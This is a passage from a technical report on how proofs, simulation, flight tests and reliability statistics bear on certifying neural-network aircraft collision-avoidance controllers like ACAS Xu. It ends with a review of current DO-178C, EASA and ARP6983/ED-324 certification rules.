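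The investigators also found causes outside both cockpits. BFU describes the international and national rules on TCAS as incomplete and partly contradictory. The company responsible for air traffic control had for years tolerated a single controller working during quiet periods at night. *AIRHILT* gives the usual lesson, that a TCAS advisory must always take precedence over a controller's instruction. That rule makes the assumption about the other aircraft more likely to hold, but it depends on regulation and training, which an analysis of a network's weights would not cover.

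### How often pilots follow advisories

TCAS relies on a simple model of the pilot. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that TCAS first projects a standard climb and a standard descent to choose a direction, and then projects the possible advisories in that direction. Each projection assumes that the pilot waits five seconds and then accelerates steadily at a quarter of gravity, about 8 ft/s². Under that model, an aircraft in level flight reaches 1,500 ft/min about eight seconds after the advisory, whereas the Boeing at Überlingen took 14 seconds.

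Advisories typically come 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision, so a five-second delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the time available.

Measured responses often differ from the model.

| Evidence | Advisories covered | Followed correctly | Opposite manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study described in *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* | TCAS advisories | At most 13% | 23% |
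| EUROCONTROL radar study, headline figures | All types, over 12 months in core Europe | 38% | 34% |
| *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* | Climb and descend only | Never above 30% | Up to 22% |

In the first row, another 64% of pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently. The headline figures for the EUROCONTROL study come from IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint reminder from the international federations of controllers and pilots. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) is the study itself; RAs are resolution advisories. Its 2021 edition added a second method of assessing compliance and corrected small errors, so the headline figures may differ from the latest ones.

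These percentages are not the share of pilots who ignore danger. Radar data arrive with a delay, and the estimated vertical rate can be wrong, so some apparent failures may be measurement errors. Some pilots may also have seen the other aircraft and judged that no manoeuvre was necessary. Still, the EUROCONTROL presentation found that vertical separation was significantly smaller when pilots did not respond correctly.

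A little arithmetic shows how much this limits the value of a better network. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Suppose the ratio is 0.05 when pilots follow every advisory, and that a share p of pilots ignore the system completely. The overall ratio is

R = 0.05(1 − p) + p

If p is 0.1, R is 0.145, nearly three times as high. A perfect network would lower it only to 0.1. (The figures are invented, and pilots who manoeuvre the wrong way would make matters worse.)

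*Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) makes a more detailed calculation of this kind for a system that can advise a climb or descent, a turn and a change of speed at once. It uses a separate probability that the pilot responds to each instruction. The less likely pilots are to respond, the more the speed advisory can help, since a pilot who misses the other two may still follow it. But giving three instructions at once may make a pilot less likely to follow any one of them.

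An unmanned aircraft that automatically carries out advisories avoids much of this problem on its own side, but the crew of the other aircraft may still respond late or in the wrong direction.

### Too little and too much reliance

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished disuse of automation, in which people neglect a system that would help them, from misuse, in which they rely on it too much. They identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse. John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that designers should aim for trust that matches what the system can do, rather than as much trust as possible.

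False alarms alone do not make it sensible to refuse advisories. If only one advisory in 100 is necessary, but a collision would be at least 1,000 times as bad as a needless manoeuvre, a pilot who weighed the two would follow every advisory. The 2011 study of pilot behaviour attributes the damage to a high false alarm rate combined with pilots' own priorities. A pilot who gives more weight to a controller's instruction, or to the view out of the window, may reasonably discount a system that is usually wrong. The study concludes that the main problem is the mismatch between the pilots TCAS was designed for and the pilots who use it.

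The same conflict could arise in the operations Christensen and colleagues describe, since the pilot must check each advisory before following it. A quick check could catch a dangerous advisory, such as a descent towards high ground, but it takes time and allows the pilot to refuse a correct one. A closed-loop guarantee for that system would have to include the check, with limits on how long it takes and how often the pilot refuses.

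Pilots are more likely to rely too much on a system when it is silent. A pilot who takes the absence of an advisory as evidence that the sky is clear may stop looking for other aircraft. But an advisory can also be absent because TCAS withholds advisories at low altitude or because the sensors have missed an intruder. Calling the networks "proved safe" could encourage the same mistake by implying that the proof covers every flight.

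Training can correct some of these expectations. The controllers' and pilots' federations recommend regular training in how TCAS works and what it cannot do. Guidance from EUROCONTROL and the airlines' association IATA sets out what crews should do, such as telling the controller at once when an advisory takes them off their assigned course. Hearing this might warn a controller who is about to issue a conflicting instruction, although at Überlingen the crew's message came only 13 seconds before the collision.

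### Checking a model in a new environment

Engineers can test whether a verified model still fits when a system moves to a new environment. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-step method for doing this with systems that estimate their position using a camera and a neural network.

The method first divides the possible states into tiles and records how often each size of estimation error occurs in each tile. It then turns each frequency into an interval that probably contains the true probability. For example, if the estimate were right in 80 of 100 trials, a standard 95% interval would run from about 71% to 87%. The result is an interval Markov decision process, which resembles the process behind ACAS X but has ranges instead of exact probabilities.

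Second, a program called a model checker calculates the lowest probability of safe behaviour consistent with all the intervals. Peper and colleagues write this lower bound as 1 − β.

Third, they collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely it is that the new error probabilities still lie within the old intervals. They update a uniform prior with Bayes' rule, draw many possible sets of probabilities from the result, and use the share that falls within the intervals as their confidence. In the example, if the estimate were again right in 80 of 100 trials, the confidence would be about 96%, but if it were right in only 60, the confidence would be about 1%. The final guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system behaves safely with probability at least 1 − β.

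The method was tested on a simulated agent that has to use noisy estimates of a target's position to reach the target without hitting a barrier.

| | Original environment (4 tests) | Shifted environment (10 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 100% | 2.5% to 50.5% |
| Confidence that the model still holds | 0.65 to 0.78 | 0.00 |

The separation is clear, but about half the runs or more failed in every shifted environment. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller shifts because they could not establish whether the model still covered them. A collision-avoidance system would need a test that detects much smaller changes, because an increase in failures from one in a million to one in 10,000 would already be serious.

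The confidence figure is also a median over the tiles, which Peper and colleagues chose because tiles with little data would otherwise dominate the result. But a median can stay high while the model is wrong in almost half the tiles, so it does not establish their formal guarantee, which requires the whole model to hold. In Genin and colleagues' experiment on collision avoidance, the network's decision mattered for the guarantee in only 0.8% of cells, and a median could miss a change in every one of them.

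The method would be hard to apply to ACAS Xu as it stands. The agent's world has 576 tiles and 200 estimates for each. At the same rate, ACAS Xu's 1.2 billion states would need 240 billion estimates. Peper and colleagues say scale is the main limitation and suggest adaptive tiles, which could be large where little changes and small where precision matters. The check also runs on data collected beforehand, so it could help an operator decide whether to fly in a new region but could not warn a pilot during an encounter.

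### Simulation, flight tests and monitoring in service

Simulation can include the conditions that proofs leave out, such as turning intruders, slow pilots and noisy sensors, each as often as it is likely to occur. It can therefore estimate how often collisions happen, whereas a proof establishes only whether they are possible under its assumptions. The estimate is only as accurate as the traffic model. If the model rarely produces slow overtaking aircraft, even a large number of simulated encounters will provide little evidence about them.

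Random simulation also wastes most of its effort on encounters that end safely. Adaptive stress testing addresses this with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The program controls the random events in a simulation, such as sensor errors and pilots' responses, and earns a reward for reaching a near mid-air collision through events that are as probable as possible. In effect, it looks for the sequence of events x₁, ..., x_T that ends in a collision and has the largest value of

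log p(x₁) + ... + log p(x_T)

where p(x) is the probability of each event. Researchers have applied the method to ACAS X. A failure that needs only a slightly slow pilot is more urgent than one that needs five unlikely sensor errors in a row, and a counterexample from a proof does not rank failures in this way. On the other hand, a search that finds no failure does not show that none exists.

Flight tests use the real equipment, so they can reveal a sensor that loses intruders during turns, a delayed radio link to a remote pilot, or an aircraft that turns more slowly than its model. Julian and Kochenderfer mention that NASA has flown demonstrations of ACAS Xu on its Ikhana unmanned aircraft. Such tests cover few encounters, and because the crews expect those encounters, the tests are poor evidence of how surprised pilots respond.

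Monitoring in service supplies that evidence because it records what ordinary crews do. Transponders report advisories to ground radar stations, so the EUROCONTROL study could assess compliance without observers in cockpits. *Traffic Alert And Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* (Drozdowski, 2021) provides further statistics from the same region to support safety studies. Airlines can also use data recorded on their own aircraft, and IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* gives guidance on doing so.

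Engineers could use these records to help estimate q by listing a proof's assumptions and counting the real encounters that satisfied all of them. The compliance figures suggest that q would be low for crewed aircraft. A proof that required responses as good as those EUROCONTROL counted as correct would apply to at most about 38% of the advisories in the headline figures. Engineers could then extend the proof to cover the most common violations of its assumptions, or try to make those violations rarer.

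Monitoring can also show when an old assumption has stopped being true. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* describes how TCAS began to alert excessively as airspace became denser, and was difficult to adapt because its rules were complicated. With ACAS X, engineers can change the model of the traffic and compute a new table. If neural networks have replaced the table, they must also retrain the networks and repeat the proofs.

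## How much reliability a proof can support

A proof establishes that certain failures cannot happen under its assumptions. A regulator also needs to know how often failures will happen in service, and for catastrophic failures in transport aircraft the usual target is less than one per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years (*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, 1993). Because each aircraft has many critical systems, Littlewood and Strigini do not consider the target unreasonable.

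### Why testing alone falls short

Suppose that software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is exp(−λT). To be 95% confident that λ is below 10⁻⁹, engineers need a test so long that software with a higher rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

exp(−10⁻⁹ T) ≤ 0.05

T ≥ ln 20 / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours

Three billion hours is about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need 342 years, and a single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

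Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, justify the constant rate by treating each input as a separate chance to fail. If a program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, its chance of failing within t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − exp(−Kpt)

If a system fails on one in a billion ten-hour flights, testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and one failure would still be too little data for a good estimate.

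Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten testing enough, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Each fix can also introduce a new fault, so tests of the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

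Redundancy works well against hardware faults, so engineers have tried it for software too. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Networks trained on the same lookup table would probably also fail on the same inputs, especially where two advisories have nearly equal scores.

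Bayesian statistics lets an assessor combine test results with earlier beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini show that for an assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, t₀ hours without failure give the software a chance of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of surviving another t hours. A billion failure-free hours therefore give only an even chance of surviving a billion more. An assessor who starts with a strong belief in the software can reach a stronger conclusion, but in that case most of the confidence comes from the belief, which needs its own justification.

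### Counting encounters instead of hours

A collision-avoidance system has to act only when another aircraft comes close. For such systems, Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring the probability of failure on demand, which is the probability that the system fails when it has to act. Suppose an aircraft has one dangerous encounter every 10,000 flight hours. A target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour then allows the system to fail in one encounter in 100,000, and engineers need about 300,000 failure-free encounters to show this with 95% confidence. Collecting these in flight would still take three billion hours, but a computer can simulate them.

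Julian and colleagues' simulations of the ACAS Xu networks produced 1,451 near mid-air collisions, enough to keep the sampling error to about 5% either way. The main constraint is therefore now the realism of the simulation rather than the number of tests.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make a similar point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short retrospective on their earlier paper. Faster computers have made very long tests feasible, so the remaining doubts are increasingly about the test equipment and the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output was correct. An oracle can easily recognise a near mid-air collision, but a wrong advisory that happens to do no harm is harder to detect, particularly if the only standard of comparison is a lookup table that may itself be wrong.

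### The probability of perfection

Littlewood and Strigini also argue in the 2011 article that engineers often draw the wrong kind of conclusion from good practice and formal proofs. These methods are meant to remove faults altogether, so they are evidence that a program has no faults, but not that it fails at some particular rate, such as once in a million hours.

The probability of perfection is the chance that a component has no faults relative to its specification, and so will never fail. A given network either has a fault or does not, so this probability is a degree of belief, which is how confident an assessor should be that the network has no faults.

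In 2012, Bev Littlewood and John Rushby used this idea to analyse a system with two channels, either of which can make the system safe. In a collision-avoidance system, channel A could be a neural network and channel B a simple monitor that replaces dangerous advisories. Let p_A be the probability that A fails in a random encounter, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect, so

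P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

If the network fails in one encounter in 10,000 and the assessor is 99% confident that the monitor is perfect, the bound is one in a million.

Multiplying two failure probabilities in this way would be a mistake, as the experiment with 27 versions showed, because a hard encounter can make both channels fail. But whether B has a fault was settled when engineers built it and does not depend on which encounter comes next. So "A fails in this encounter" and "B is imperfect" are independent events once p_A and p_B are known.

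Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and an assessor's doubts about the two may be connected. If the same engineers misunderstood how quickly the aircraft turns, both the network's training data and the monitor's safe region could be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby add a third number, C, for the chance of an error that would defeat both channels, which gives a bound of roughly C + p_A × p_B. If C is one in 1,000, it is a thousand times larger than the product in the example. The bound covers only failures to act when necessary, so an assessor must separately add the risk from a monitor that intervenes wrongly.

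Perfection is a realistic hope only for some components and specifications. Bak and Tran found real collisions with the 45 ACAS Xu networks, so the probability that those networks always keep aircraft apart is zero. A small monitor is a better candidate for perfection. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet.

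### Combining a proof with failure-free operation

An assessor who has a proof and a record of failure-free operation can combine them using Bayes' rule. Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before any operation, that the network is perfect. If an imperfect network fails with probability p in each encounter, then after n encounters without a failure the probability of perfection rises to

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

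The difficulty is that nobody knows p. Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at City, University of London did much to develop, assumes whichever value gives the worst prediction. The chance of failure in the next encounter is then at most the largest value, over all p, of

(1 − θ) p (1 − p)ⁿ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

The worst case is a p near 1/n, because a network with a much larger p would probably have failed already, and one with a much smaller p will probably not fail next time. For example, if θ is 0.9 and the network has handled 1,000 encounters without failing, the worst p is about one in 1,000, and the chance of failure in the next encounter is at most about 4 in 100,000.

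The table gives the chance that a system with no failures so far will operate for a further period without failing, and shows how much that chance depends on the initial confidence.

| Length of the further period | No initial opinion | 90% initial confidence in perfection, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the period so far | 50% | 97.4% |
| 10 times as long | 9.1% | 92.7% |
| 100 times as long | 1.0% | 90.5% |

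The last column never falls below 90% because a perfect system does not wear out. This makes the probability of perfection especially useful for systems that will be in service for decades. By the same reasoning, the assessor can never rule out the remaining 10% by argument alone.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- Given p, the result of one encounter does not affect the chance of failure in the next. The unit has to be a whole encounter, because a network's decisions in successive seconds are closely related.
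- Past encounters come from the same mix as future ones. Ten thousand encounters with slow aircraft are weak evidence about fast ones.
- The network stays the same. Retraining it resets n to zero.
- The initial confidence does not already include the operating record. An assessor who trusts a proof partly because the network has never failed would count the same evidence twice.
- Someone would have noticed a failure.

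In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini expected that combining different kinds of evidence would increase confidence, but not dramatically. However, they were considering an assessor whose initial belief rests on a developer's track record, and they thought such records justified only modest confidence. A proof could justify much more if the assessor has good reason to trust it.

### The risk that remains after a proof

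The earlier formula for a system's overall failure rate assumed that a proof removes every failure within the checked conditions. A proof can be wrong, however, or can rest on a false assumption about the software or the aircraft. Let e be the chance of this. With q still the share of encounters that stay within the verified conditions, the risk per encounter is at most

F = q e f_in + (1 − q) f_out

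Here f_in is the failure rate within those conditions if the proof is wrong, and f_out is the failure rate outside them.

In an illustrative case, 1% of encounters leave the verified conditions (q = 0.99), e = 0.01, f_in = 0.001 and f_out = 0.01. The first term is 0.0000099 and the second is 0.0001, so the total is about 1.1 in 10,000. A perfect proof would remove only the first term, reducing the risk by about 9%. Halving the number of encounters that leave the verified conditions would reduce it by about 45%.

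The original proof is still useful. If the network had a fault and nobody had checked it, the total risk would be about 10.9 in 10,000. In this example, a proof that is 99% likely to be right reduces that risk tenfold, and almost all of the remaining risk lies outside the range the proof covers.

The balance changes with the figures.

| Change to the example | Risk per 10,000 encounters | Reduction from a perfect proof |
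|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 9% |
| 10% of encounters leave the verified conditions | 10.1 | 1% |
| 0.1% of encounters leave them | 0.2 | 50% |
| f_in = 0.01 | 2.0 | 50% |
| f_in = 1 | 100 | 99% |

The last row matters because f_in is hard to estimate. As Littlewood and Strigini point out, people who learn that a proof is wrong still know nothing about the true failure rate, which could be very low or very high. The result in the original example therefore depends heavily on the assumption that f_in is only one in 1,000.

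A record of failure-free operation can supply what is missing. Here e is the chance that the network is not perfect within the verified conditions, so e = 0.01 corresponds to θ = 0.99. By the conservative method, after about 370 failure-free encounters within those conditions, the product e × f_in is at most one in 100,000, the figure the example assumed, whatever the value of f_in. An assessor with no initial opinion would need about 100,000 such encounters to reach the same figure. The greatest statistical benefit of a good proof may be that it makes a modest amount of testing much more informative.

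#### Where the figure for e could come from

Ideally, an assessor would estimate e, the probability that a proof is wrong, from the record of earlier proofs. If n earlier proofs were all right, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an assessor with no initial opinion gives the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of being right, so it would take 98 successes to justify e = 0.01. But in 2011 they complained that nobody collects data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

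The verification competition supplies a little of this evidence. The formula would give an e of about 0.7% for the 139 ACAS Xu proofs on which three tools agreed. That figure is too low, because the proofs concern the same 45 networks and so are not independent trials. The competition also tests only the verifier, whereas e has to include mistakes in the avionics software and in the model of the aircraft.

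An average also does not show that if the proof is wrong, every aircraft in the fleet has the same faulty network. An e of 0.01 means a 1% chance that the whole fleet has a problem, which a regulator may consider worse than a small independent risk on each flight.

### A proven bound on the probability of collision

Some methods build probabilities into the proof itself. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, calculated an upper bound on the probability that a version of VerticalCAS ends an encounter in a near mid-air collision. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not the Katz who led the work on Reluplex.)

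As in Julian and Kochenderfer's proofs, they divided the possible situations into cells and used Reluval to find the advisories possible in each one. Each outcome i of an advisory, such as a gentle or a hard acceleration, has a probability p_i. A program then calculated the bound for each cell c, working from the bounds for the cells that the aircraft could reach next:

bound(c) = max over possible advisories of Σ p_i × (largest bound among the cells reachable under outcome i)

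For example, suppose the previous advisory was to climb. The pilot accelerates gently upwards with probability 0.5, hard upwards with probability 0.3 and downwards with probability 0.2. Suppose also that the network might issue either of two advisories in the current cell. This example ignores the intruder's movements and uses invented bounds for the next cells.

| Advisory | Gentle climb (0.5) | Hard climb (0.3) | Wrong way (0.2) | Weighted sum |
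|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.053 |
| Clear of conflict | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.076 |

The cell's bound is the larger sum, 0.076, even if the network issues "clear of conflict" in only a small corner of the cell.

Large cells make the bound useless. In a trial with the intruder's vertical speed fixed, 340,000 cells gave a bound of 1, which any system would satisfy. Splitting the cells where the risk was greatest lowered the bound to 0.372 with 2.3 million cells and 0.0268 with 12 million. The full problem took about ten days to compute. Its bound was 0.0605 for the worst starting position 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. For two aircraft in level flight, the bound was 0.0473.

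These bounds are much weaker than the simulated collision rates for ACAS Xu, though the two are not directly comparable. The simulations average over many encounters with a different system, while 0.0605 is the bound for the worst starting position. The bound also allows for a manoeuvring intruder and for pilots who respond late or in the wrong direction, which would violate the assumptions of many yes-or-no proofs. In the risk formula, the method increases q, but the failure rate within the verified conditions is no longer zero even if the proof is right.

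The result is only as reliable as the probabilities in the model. Sydney Katz and colleagues assumed that the intruder is equally likely to accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards or keep its vertical speed. They also assumed that the ownship accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time after any advisory for or against climbing or descending. They describe this model of the aircraft's response as conservative, but it may be optimistic in one respect, because it draws a new acceleration every second independently of the last. A pilot in the model who goes the wrong way will therefore usually correct the mistake a second later, and ten wrong seconds in a row have a probability of about one in 10 million. Real pilots can persist in a mistake or in following a conflicting instruction, as the Tupolev's crew did at Überlingen. EUROCONTROL's radar data could supply better figures, but the model would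 also need to make each acceleration depend on what the pilot was already doing.

### From a safety target to a network's error rate

Engineers can also start from the acceptable risk and work out the performance a network needs. Pai (2025) does this in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety analysis allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. A neural network examines 12 successive camera images, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them.

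The system therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more images. If it fails on each with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this is

Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k = 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from 12. The result reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 at p ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at p ≤ 0.1, which gives about 0.5 in 10,000. So a network that misses one image in ten could be part of a system that misses one sign in 20,000.

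Most of that improvement comes from the independence assumption, which Pai acknowledges is false. Successive images of the same sign are very similar, so glare that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, the network detects a given sign in all 12 images or in none. The system then misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit, even though the network still meets its requirement.

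Pai defends the assumption by saying that it only sets the requirement, and that engineers must verify the finished system with realistic, correlated images. This is reasonable if they test whole approaches to a sign, not just single images. By the same calculation as for flight hours, they would need about 15,000 approaches without a miss to be 95% confident of meeting the limit. Errors in collision avoidance are correlated too, since a network that misjudges an encounter in one second will probably misjudge it in the next.

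### Estimating failure from a model of operations

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, directly estimate the failure probability of a network that detects runways during landing. They describe the expected conditions as probability distributions, simulate landings, and fit a simpler statistical model that predicts where the network fails. They use this model to choose further simulations near the boundary between success and failure. The method treats the network as a black box, so it works for networks far too large for tools such as nnenum, but it produces an estimate rather than a proof.

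In their example, the target was one failure in 10,000 approaches. They stopped after 33 iterations, when the estimated failure rate was 58 in 10,000, to show what a developer could do about a failed requirement. One option is to improve the network. Another is to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, which would meet the target.

The estimate depends on the network and on the assumed distributions of approach angle and distance to the runway. Durand and colleagues chose a normal distribution for each, with the angles centred on 3 degrees. If real approaches were steeper or spent longer at distances where the detector performs badly, the same network would fail more often. Two of the three authors worked for Xwing, a company developing autonomous aircraft, so an independent assessor would want to check these distributions against flight records.

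Restricting the detector to short distances reduces its failure rate, but another system then has to find the runway from further away, and that system's failures count toward the total. Similarly, verifying a collision-avoidance network only for a narrower range of speeds makes f_in easier to reduce, but more encounters fall under f_out.

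## What certification of a learned controller would require

Regulators require evidence that people specified, wrote and checked flight software rigorously, and they require more evidence where a failure would do more harm. They do not ask engineers to measure how often the software fails, because no feasible test could confirm failure rates as low as aircraft need. Engineers cannot produce some of the required evidence for a trained network. Regulators and standards committees are drafting alternatives, but the draft joint industry standard does not cover systems as critical as collision avoidance.

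### From the severity of a failure to the required evidence

Engineers begin by listing a system's functions and working out what happens if each one fails. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) does this for ADIMA, an experimental system in which a neural network identifies devices, such as LEDs, connected to an aircraft computer. Mistaking an LED's colour has no effect on safety. Reporting a broken LED as healthy is a major failure. Treating some other device as an LED and powering it is catastrophic, because the device could catch fire.

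The severity of the failures a component could cause determines its design assurance level, from A to E. The table below lists the usual limits for transport aircraft, and its last column shows how much of the program's structure the tests must exercise.

| Most severe failure | Level | Limit per flight hour | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | Statements, decisions and the conditions within them |
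| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | Statements and decisions |
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | Statements |
| Minor | D | 10⁻³ | None |
| No safety effect | E | None | None |

The limits apply to the failure as a whole, including hardware faults. Software is assigned an assurance level instead of a measured failure rate. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets the objectives developers must meet at each level.

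Collision-avoidance logic belongs near the top of this scale, because a wrong advisory can steer an aircraft towards the intruder. Manufacturers have usually developed TCAS II software to Level B. Christensen and colleagues assign no level to ACAS X, but they warn that an incorrect advisory could lead to a catastrophic emergency. Level B is therefore a sensible minimum for a network that replaces the ACAS Xu table. An unmanned aircraft that follows advisories without a pilot checking them might need Level A.

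### Where a trained network fails the software standard

DO-178C requires traceability, which means engineers can follow each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. This exposes missing functions and code that no requirement calls for.

A conventional version of the toy controller might contain the line "if x is at least 0.6, issue left", which traces directly to the requirement. The toy network produces the same behaviour only through several constants acting together. Engineers can still work out what so few constants do, but an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) considers it practically impossible to trace such weights to particular functions.

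The lookup table also contains many numbers that nobody wrote by hand, but each entry has a meaning that a single weight lacks. It is the score of one advisory in one situation, and engineers can recompute it from the decision process.

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Suppose a conventional program issues an alert if an intruder is close and converging. Statement coverage requires a test that reaches the alert. Decision coverage also requires a test that produces no alert. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the result on its own, so engineers would test an intruder that is close but not converging and one that is converging but not close.

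Code coverage measures reveal little about a neural network, because the same few lines of code multiply and add numbers for every input. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input exercised 100% of the code.

The toy network shows how tests can achieve full coverage and still miss a fault. A test at x = 0.3 leaves the ReLU inactive and produces "clear", while a test at x = 0.8 activates it and produces "left". Together they exercise every line and both outcomes of every decision, and both advisories are acceptable. But the network still issues "clear" for x between 0.6 and 0.65, where the requirement forbids it.

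DO-178C lets engineers keep data, such as configuration tables, separate from the code, provided they verify all the behaviour that results from the data. Dmitriev and colleagues judge such complete verification impossible for large networks. For a small network that receives only grid points, the Safety Net's check of every point comes close to complete verification.

#### Why Level D is easier

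Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a network can already meet DO-178C at Level D. They propose training the network before software development begins, then giving it to the programmers as a detailed design, which the standard calls low-level requirements. Engineers would write the higher-level requirements in ordinary language and test against those.

This argument works at Level D because the standard has no objectives at that level for low-level requirements or structural coverage. The network is still hard to understand, but Level D certification does not require anyone to understand it. Those objectives do apply at Level C and above, so the argument does not extend to collision avoidance.

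### What a formal proof already earns

DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, allows engineers to replace some reviews and tests with proofs. They have to write the property they want to prove in a precise notation, justify the method's soundness, and state and justify every assumption. If nobody independently checks a verifier's output, they also need evidence that they can rely on the verifier for this purpose, which is called tool qualification.

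Proofs can also take the place of structural coverage, if engineers show that

- they have verified each requirement completely;
- the set of requirements is complete;
- the program has no unintended dependence of outputs on inputs;
- the program contains no code without a purpose.

A proof of an ACAS Xu property is good evidence for the first item, but the ten properties fall far short of the second. A network can behave dangerously in situations that properties 1 to 4 do not cover, as in the collisions that Bak and Tran found.

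A requirement that the controller agree with the lookup table is much closer to complete, because the table specifies an advisory at every grid point. Engineers still need evidence that the table is right.

The third and fourth items are less useful for a network than for ordinary code. Nearly every output depends on every input by design, and a weight with no obvious purpose may still affect an advisory. Tests on the aircraft's own hardware are still necessary, because the compiled program may differ from the network file. DO-333 can therefore allow credit for parts of the verification, but a proof under it does not solve the traceability problem.

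### The proposed European rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 2 of its concept paper on AI, published in March 2024 (EASA, 2026). The paper contains objectives and suggests ways to meet them, but EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance.

EASA's AI levels describe how people and machines share the work, and are separate from assurance levels A to E. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system acts automatically under human oversight, and a Level 3 system acts with little or no human intervention in real time. ACAS Xu could fall into any of the three, depending on how it is used. It fits Level 1 if the pilot checks each advisory before following it, as in the operations that Christensen and colleagues describe. It would fit Level 2 if an unmanned aircraft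 turned automatically while a remote pilot supervised, and Level 3 if nobody could intervene.

The assurance level is a more serious obstacle. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer quote EASA as saying that it will initially accept only applications whose learned parts contain no Level A or B items. They add that a learned part is not assigned a lower level merely because it belongs to a larger system. Putting a network inside a Safety Net would therefore not by itself lower the network's level.

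EASA has also begun to turn its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to EASA's summary, the proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. It would first support the areas of aviation that the Act identifies, and its framework could later be extended to others.

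EASA plans a second proposal that applies the specifications to particular aviation domains. Its conference paper for September 2026 does not list that proposal among the agency's recent publications. NPA 2025-07 is itself a proposal, so an applicant cannot yet treat it as settled law.

On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds Level 3 applications, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (EASA, 2026). Comments were due by 12 August. EASA expects this to be the last concept paper under its current AI roadmap. Christensen and colleagues still use Issue 2 as their main reference because the objectives in Proposed Issue 03 may change.

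### The joint standard and the American approach

Manufacturers want one machine learning standard that both European and American regulators accept, like the one they have for software. A joint committee of the standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing one since 2019. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, describes the seventh draft of the standard of that name. The draft covers only supervised learning that stops before the system enters service, and developers cannot use it if a hazard assessment gives a level higher than Level C. The ACAS Xu networks would meet the learning condition, because they learned from a fixed table, but would exceed the level limit. A controller that learned by trial and error, like the one that Genin and colleagues tested, would fail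 both conditions.

The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot. At the time, it was aiming to publish in June 2026, but it missed that date. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's WG-114 working group page still listed ED-324 as a draft due for publication on 31 December 2026. EUROCAE expects companion documents on example applications and reinforcement learning in June 2027.

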